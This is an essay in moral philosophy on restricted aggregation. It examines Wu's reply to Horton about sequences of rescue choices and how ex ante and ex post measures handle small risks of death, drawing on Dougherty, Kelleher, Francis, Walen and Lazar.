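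Moral Equivalence makes sense on the Immediate Perspective and Sequences to Outcomes on the Planning Perspective, so Horton's argument works only if both perspectives apply to the same case. The two perspectives lead to the same acts when there are finitely many choices and preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Wu thinks this is why we tend to assume that both perspectives apply. Restricted aggregation is not transitive, so its defenders have to choose between them.

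On the Immediate Perspective, the rescuer saves D, E and F. Nothing she does on Monday affects the people on the other four islands or her power to help them later, so Wu argues that they give her no reason to act on Monday. He compares this to having the power to improve David Attenborough's lunch next Sunday by snapping one's fingers. If nothing done before Sunday affects the lunch or the power, the lunch gives nobody a reason to act on Monday.

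According to Wu, the rescuer saves A, B and C on the Planning Perspective. He only sketches a defense of this. Suppose a friend asks on Monday for a promise not to snap on Sunday. The promise would leave the power to snap intact, but Attenborough's lunch still seems to be a reason not to promise, because the promise would change what there is reason to do on Sunday. Perhaps saving A on Monday changes the rescuer's later reasons in a similar way.

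He had anticipated both replies, and Wu adapts Horton's objections to the islands. In the first, the rescuer could also save A, B and C all at once on Monday. On the Immediate Perspective she would have to do so, but without that option she would have to save D, E and F one by one. In the second, she has a weak heart and may die after Monday's choice. On the Planning Perspective, whom she should save on Monday would depend on whether she will survive. Wu answers that each objection relies on the rival perspective. The first depends on the assumption that only the final outcome matters, and the second on the assumption that only the people affected on Monday matter. A defender who settles on one perspective may no longer find the objection to it troubling.

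### What a critic can still press

The islands case remains troubling because the rescuer knows the whole sequence in advance, so she can see on Sunday evening that three correct choices will save half of what she could have saved. Suppose she can bind herself that evening to save A, B and C, but only if 1,000 of the people on C each lose a finger. On the Immediate Perspective she should accept, because she would still save 2 lives, 80 arms and 2,200 fingers instead of 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. She would be letting a thousand people lose a finger just to stop herself from making three choices that she believes are right. Her conclusion is hard to dismiss as a prejudice in favour of planning, since she reaches it by looking at the effects of a single choice.

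Hart would treat independent choices separately, and the choices between islands do not interact, so his view gives some support to deciding day by day. But he could tolerate the second horn of Horton's earlier dilemma partly because neither set of added claims dominated the other. On the islands, she leaves twice as many people without help as she saves at every level of claim strength, so this reason does not apply to her choices taken together.

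Planning ahead also has a serious drawback. A rescuer who has saved A and B must, on Wednesday, let the person on F die in order to save 3,200 fingers, which restricted aggregation was supposed to forbid. She cannot say that someone on A balances that death, because the people on A are now safe whatever she does.

Wu's account of planning also has a gap. The rescuer can reach eight outcomes, not two. Saving A, B and F is better than saving A, B and C, because the only difference is that it prevents a death rather than the loss of 3,200 fingers. Replacing A with D improves the outcome again, as does then replacing B with E. But the result, saving D, E and F, is worse than saving A, B and C. Each of the eight outcomes is worse than another, so the instruction to choose one of the best can't be followed without a rule for more than two options. Kowalczyk (2024) notes in *A new puzzle for limited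 aggregation* that Voorhoeve set that problem aside when he stated his principle.

Tadros published his chapter the year before Horton's corridor argument appeared, and the abstract of *Localized Restricted Aggregation* contains no principle about series of choices. Wu's article does not discuss him. The most promising position for Tadros may be one that Wu suggests in passing, that the right perspective depends on whether the same people are affected repeatedly. In Parfit's community the same people are affected repeatedly, so the community can plan and choose the minutes. On the islands each person is affected once, and respect for separate persons may forbid the rescuer to combine reasons from different days. This would give a principled answer to both cases, but the rescuer would still knowingly save half as many people.

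Wu seems to have received little direct reply. PhilArchive's list of works citing Horton's article includes Wu's paper but no answer to it, though the latest dated entries are from 2024. Kowalczyk builds a new puzzle from the same cycle of lives, arms and fingers, using uncertainty instead of a sequence.

Wu has since rejected restricted aggregation. In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a manuscript he lists as under review, he calls it the Compromise View and names Tadros among its developers. He asks how much it matters if a googol people (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) each wait a few extra minutes for a show. If it matters enormously, we should distrust the intuition that no number of such delays could justify leaving a collapsed stagehand without help. If it matters little, he thinks the importance of what happens to different people never adds up, even when they face equal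 harms.

Tadros could reply that how much the delay matters depends on the alternatives, which would fit his claim that context determines which facts ground duties. Wu considers this answer and finds it "baffling". Wu's new argument does not depend on sequences, so a defender of restricted aggregation can reject it and still use his reply to Horton.

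## Whether a small chance of death counts as a small harm

Each press of a button in Horton's corridor gives somebody a tiny chance of death, so the case also raises the question for Tadros of whether that chance is a small claim or a claim against death. If it is a small claim, headaches can count against it. It can then never count against someone else's certain death, though it can counterbalance other reasons for saving that person. If it is a claim against death, no number of headaches can count against it.

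The local restriction determines which harms a rescuer may weigh against each other, but not how to measure a harm that may never happen. Any verdict about risk therefore requires adding a claim to the view, and Tadros might reject that claim.

The ex ante answer measures a person's claim by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose again that a claim against certain death has a strength of 100 and a claim against a headache has a strength of 0.001. A person facing a one-in-a-million chance of death then has a claim with a strength of 0.0001, a tenth of the strength of the claim against a headache. Under the local restriction, a single claim against a headache may be weighed against this person's claim, and it outweighs it.

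The ex post answer measures a claim by the harm that someone will in fact suffer. A rescuer often knows that someone will die without knowing who. Francis (2024) explains in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that, on the usual ex post approach, the rescuer should treat that death like the death of a known person. But if it is unlikely that anyone will die, many ex post views imply that all the claims are small. The two answers therefore tend to agree when there is one tiny risk and disagree when there are a great many.

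### Repeating a tiny risk

Suppose a million people each take a pill that cures their own headache but has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing them. The expected number of deaths is one. The chance that everybody survives is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one death is about 63%. If ten million people take the pill, that chance rises to about 99.995%.

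Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that two common judgments are inconsistent. One is that we may not cure many people's headaches rather than save someone else's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, as when we drive a friend to the airport. In his example, people have swallowed a poison that will give them a headache and then kill them, and a rescuer can bring each of them one of two antidotes. The reliable antidote is certain to save the person's life but leaves the headache. The chancy antidote cures the headache too, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. The argument runs as follows:

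1. The rescuer may bring the chancy antidote to one person.
2. If so, she may bring it to any sequence of people in the same position.
3. So she may bring it to any sequence of people.
4. If the sequence is long enough, it is nearly certain that about one person in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
5. So she may make that pattern nearly certain.
6. With the reliable antidote, everyone would have lived with a headache. So she may make it nearly certain that she cures 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one life.
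7. If it is wrong to bring about a distribution of benefits and harms, it is wrong to make that distribution nearly certain.
8. So she may cure 999,999,999 people's headaches rather than save someone else's life.

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 7 are premises, and step 4 follows from the law of large numbers. Dougherty doesn't say which of the two judgments we should give up. Alastair Norcross gave a similar argument in 1998, but his relied on the transitivity of "better than", which many opponents of aggregation would not grant. Dougherty's argument doesn't rank outcomes.

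Derek Parfit would probably have rejected step 2, since he held that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when people will take it very many times. Dougherty thinks this view is mistaken about independent risks. Someone who wonders on Tuesday whether she left the gas on should consider only Tuesday's risk, not how often she has gone out without checking. The case would be different if each risk increased the next, as when every extra child in a small lifeboat doubles the chance that it will sink, but one person's antidote has no effect on another's.

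Tadros can easily accept the first premise. Each choice affects only one person, so nobody weighs her life against anyone else's headache, and a restriction on combining different people's claims does not apply. He has more reason to question step 7, which treats a distribution as the same however it comes about. In the sequence, the rescuer gives each person the antidote that offers that person the better prospects, whereas in a single choice between one life and a billion headaches, the dying person's prospects are worse from the start.

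Dougherty considers a principle that would support this reply. It permits a rescuer to let someone die for the sake of many small benefits only when doing so improves everyone's prospects at the time she acts. He rejects it because of another case, borrowed from Michael Otsuka. A billion people have swallowed the poison, and a roulette wheel will distribute the antidotes. The rescuer can make a billion vials of an antidote that saves lives but leaves the headaches, or one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures the headaches. If a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth taking to cure a headache, the second option improves everyone's prospects, but one person is certain to get nothing and die. Dougherty thinks it would be wrong to choose it. If so, the local restriction needs a measure other than the ex ante one here, even though everyone at risk also stands to benefit.

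### Risks that people run for their own benefit

Governments make similar choices. Britain's health service gives out millions of painkillers for headaches, and John Broome points out that the money spent on them would eventually be enough to save a life. He infers that enough headaches matter as much as one life. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, accepts the policy but rejects the inference. Each citizen could reasonably accept a slightly greater chance of missing some life-saving treatment in return for guaranteed relief from headaches in hospital. The policy then weighs each person's benefits against that same person's risks, as people do when they drive to a shop to buy aspirin. Kelleher argues that the policy is permissible only to the extent that this justification works.

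This explains why the million people may take their pills. It does not apply to Horton's corridor, where the people at risk have no headaches and gain nothing. Real policies often fall between these two cases, because a driver fetching her own aspirin also endangers pedestrians, and a patient who already has a fatal disease is not accepting a remote risk in exchange for a painkiller.

Kelleher agrees with Dougherty about the roulette wheel, so he has to explain why the same exchange is acceptable in a hospital. He argues that the health service already shows enough concern for people's lives by paying for intensive care and cancer treatment, so it may give some weight to the risks they would choose to take. The person at the wheel has not shown that concern, though Kelleher thinks she could eventually give people what they want if she faced the same choice day after day. This view fits ordinary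 judgments about public spending, but it is an odd justification to give the one person who gets no vial, because her prospects were the same whether or not the rescuer had saved her before.

Adding Kelleher's distinction to Tadros's view would require little change in principle, because the local restriction already concerns claims held by different people. But it would leave Tadros without an answer when one group bears the risk and another benefits.

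Kelleher also has a case in which tiny risks seem to count against a certain death. A doctor on an island of 300,000,001 people has enough medicine either to cure the one person who is dying or to reduce everyone else's risk of dying from the same disease by one in ten million. The second option should prevent about 30 deaths. Kelleher stipulates that each healthy person would be just as happy to be rid of a headache as to have their risk reduced, so ex ante their claims are no stronger than claims to headache relief. Yet he thinks the doctor may well be required to choose the second option.

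He will not switch to the ex post measure to explain this. Suppose Alice has a 99% chance of dying, and we cure someone else's headache instead of helping her. If she survives, the ex post measure implies that she never had a claim to our help, which is hard to believe. Kelleher instead proposes that relevance should hold between goods rather than claims, so a prevented headache is not relevant to a prevented death, however weak or strong anyone's claim is. Tadros could adopt this more easily than most, since his view is about facts that ground duties, and claims are only one way to describe those facts. But he would have to give up the idea that a rescuer owes the restriction to each person with a strong claim.

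### A hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

Francis keeps the claims but changes how they become relevant. In his main case, a rescuer can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. The expected number of deaths is 800 in New York and 100 in Texas. On the standard ex ante view, each New Yorker's claim is too weak to be relevant to a certain death. On the most common ex post views, the New Yorkers' claims are weak because probably no New Yorker will die. Both kinds of view therefore favour the Texans, and Francis argues that both are wrong.

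Tadros argues against the ex ante view by imagining a lottery that will kill exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. A rescuer can either stop the lottery or save Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker still faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted. It would even favour saving Ted's hand over saving a trillion people, if a lottery were to pick the trillion from a large enough population.

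Johann Frick replies to such cases that ex ante claims are only part of morality and that effects on people's well-being can outweigh them. Lazar objects in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that considerations of well-being, if unrestricted, could then outweigh a claim to life in the headache case too.

Francis's case against the ex post view starts with 99 million people who each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets. If the lottery goes ahead, there is a 99% chance that one of them will die. The rescuer can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. An ex post theorist has to treat this like a case in which one person holds all 99 million tickets, and so has to say that the rescuer must stop the lottery. But if Bill, one of the ticket holders, were the only entrant, the rescuer could surely leave him with his tiny risk and prevent the broken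 fingers. Bill's prospects are the same in both lotteries. Francis holds that the strength and relevance of one person's claim cannot depend on how many other people have equally strong claims. He calls this the Individualist Restriction, and he thinks anyone who opposes full aggregation out of respect for separate persons should accept it.

An ex post theorist can answer that the lottery will very probably have a real victim, and that this person, whoever it is, has a strong claim. Francis asks who has this claim. If Bill does, he should also have it in the one-person lottery, since his ticket is the same. Steuwer has suggested assigning such claims to people identified by descriptions such as "the person who loses most". Francis replies that when everybody has the same information, each claim should match its holder's own estimate of her risk, and no entrant believes that she faces a 99%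 chance of death. This is a good answer if we should justify a choice to each person in advance, but there is less reason to accept it if we should justify the choice to the eventual victim.

Together, the two arguments imply that the rescuer in the case of the Texans should save the New Yorkers. If 800 random deaths should outweigh Ted's, each New Yorker's small risk must be relevant to a death that is certain. By the Individualist Restriction, the risk stays relevant when the New Yorkers' fates are linked so that either all of them die or none do.

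To make this consistent, Francis separates three kinds of strength that Voorhoeve's principle treats as one. On his proposal, how much a claim adds to the total and how far it can make other claims irrelevant both depend on the expected loss. How well it can remain relevant when it faces stronger claims depends on the worst harm the person might suffer. A small risk of death may therefore count against a certain death, but it cannot make a competing headache irrelevant.

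The view has the unwelcome implication that a rescuer should spare everyone in Texas a migraine, if enough people live there, rather than save one Californian who will be picked at random. Francis points out that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may cause between 100 and 330 deaths a year, and it is far from obvious that we must stop making these systems. But pollution has many sources, and people may tolerate these deaths only because it is so hard to see what caused them.

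The problem gets worse if Tadros adopts the proposal. Suppose group A contains one person who is sure to die and a million others, one of whom, selected at random, will die. Group B contains one person who is sure to die and a million people with headaches. On Francis's own version, the certain death in A makes the headaches irrelevant, and the rescuer saves A. On the local restriction, the two certain deaths balance first. The headaches may then be weighed against the remaining one-in-a-million risks of death, and they outweigh those risks by 1,000 to 100. The rescuer therefore lets two people die instead of one in order to cure headaches. Tadros's amendment about the sore throat might turn this into a coin toss, which is little better. With the ex post measure, the random death counts as a death and the rescuer saves A.

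### Walen's two measures

If each measure fails in some cases, a rescuer might use both, but then she needs a rule for choosing between them. Walen proposes that she normally use the ex post measure when people know that the interests at stake conflict. On his view, the ex ante measure applies when everyone's claims align, or come close enough that one group has a duty to waive its conflicting claims for the sake of others.

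This proposal easily handles the case of the million people with pills, because each wants the same exchange. A pedestrian's interests conflict with those of a driver fetching aspirin, but she may have a duty to waive her claim against such a small risk, just as she would want others to waive theirs. Adding the proposal to Tadros's view would keep headaches from counting against a random death whenever the claims really conflict, while leaving people free to take everyday risks.

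The verdict then depends on who has a duty to waive a claim. At the roulette wheel, everyone's prospects improve, but everyone also knows that one person will be left to die. The proposal gives Dougherty's verdict only if that person has no duty to waive her claim in advance. It also implies that a policy-maker who merely affirms that individual choices are permissible should not adopt a new perspective on risk, while one who regulates to address emergent problems should assess the regulation as a single act of her own. Two policies could lead to the same deaths and the same benefits but call for different measures. Tadros already thinks that context determines which facts ground duties, so he may find this less troubling than most.

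### Lazar's attempt to permit repeated risks

Lazar wants a principle that lets a rescuer repeat a small risk whenever she may take it once. In his most developed proposal, he always measures a person's own interest ex ante and the interests opposed to it ex post. He discounts the opposed interests by their probability, then adds up the relevant ones. The person has a claim only if the total does not "sufficiently outweigh" her interest. As a guide, Lazar asks whether the person would have to bear her risk to prevent what the others can expect to suffer.

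Suppose a rescuer can either spare one person a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death or spare ten million people a 90% chance of a headache each. Lazar thinks the first person would have to accept her risk to prevent nine million expected headaches, so she has no claim. None of the others would have to bear a probable headache to spare her so small a risk, so they do have claims, and the rescuer should help them. If the rescuer faces this choice 9,000 times with different people, the risks add up to 0.9 expected deaths. The people facing headaches then lose their claims, since each would have to put up with a headache to prevent 0.9 expected deaths. With no claims on either side, the rescuer may do whatever produces the most expected well-being, which can mean curing the headaches. So curing the headaches can be permissible whether she considers the choices singly or as a series.

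Lazar's proposal also avoids the worst result of the ex ante view. If one person has a 50% chance of dying and ten million others each have a one-in-a-million chance, his proposal implies that the rescuer should help the ten million, because ten expected deaths outweigh half an expected death.

He admits that on this proposal a rescuer may cure enough headaches even if doing so is certain to kill one unknown person in a billion. The proposal raises a further difficulty for Tadros, because it makes whether someone has a claim depend on the combined interests of everyone relevant on the other side, whereas the local restriction compares claims one pair at a time. Francis's Individualist Restriction also forbids combining interests in this way. Lazar's guiding question is a version of the sacrifice test that Tadros rejects because of the lost fingers case, though Lazar says his principle does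 not require it.

Lazar suggests that readers who cannot accept the unknown person's death can use the ex post measure throughout, provided they also explain why a series of risky acts may be permissible when a single act with the same overall risk is not. Wu's reply to Horton is one such explanation. This combination would let Tadros keep the judgment that headaches never count against a death, even a random one. But a rescuer would then be allowed to press the buttons in the corridor one at a time but not to pull a single lever that pressed them all, although the same people would face the same chances either way.
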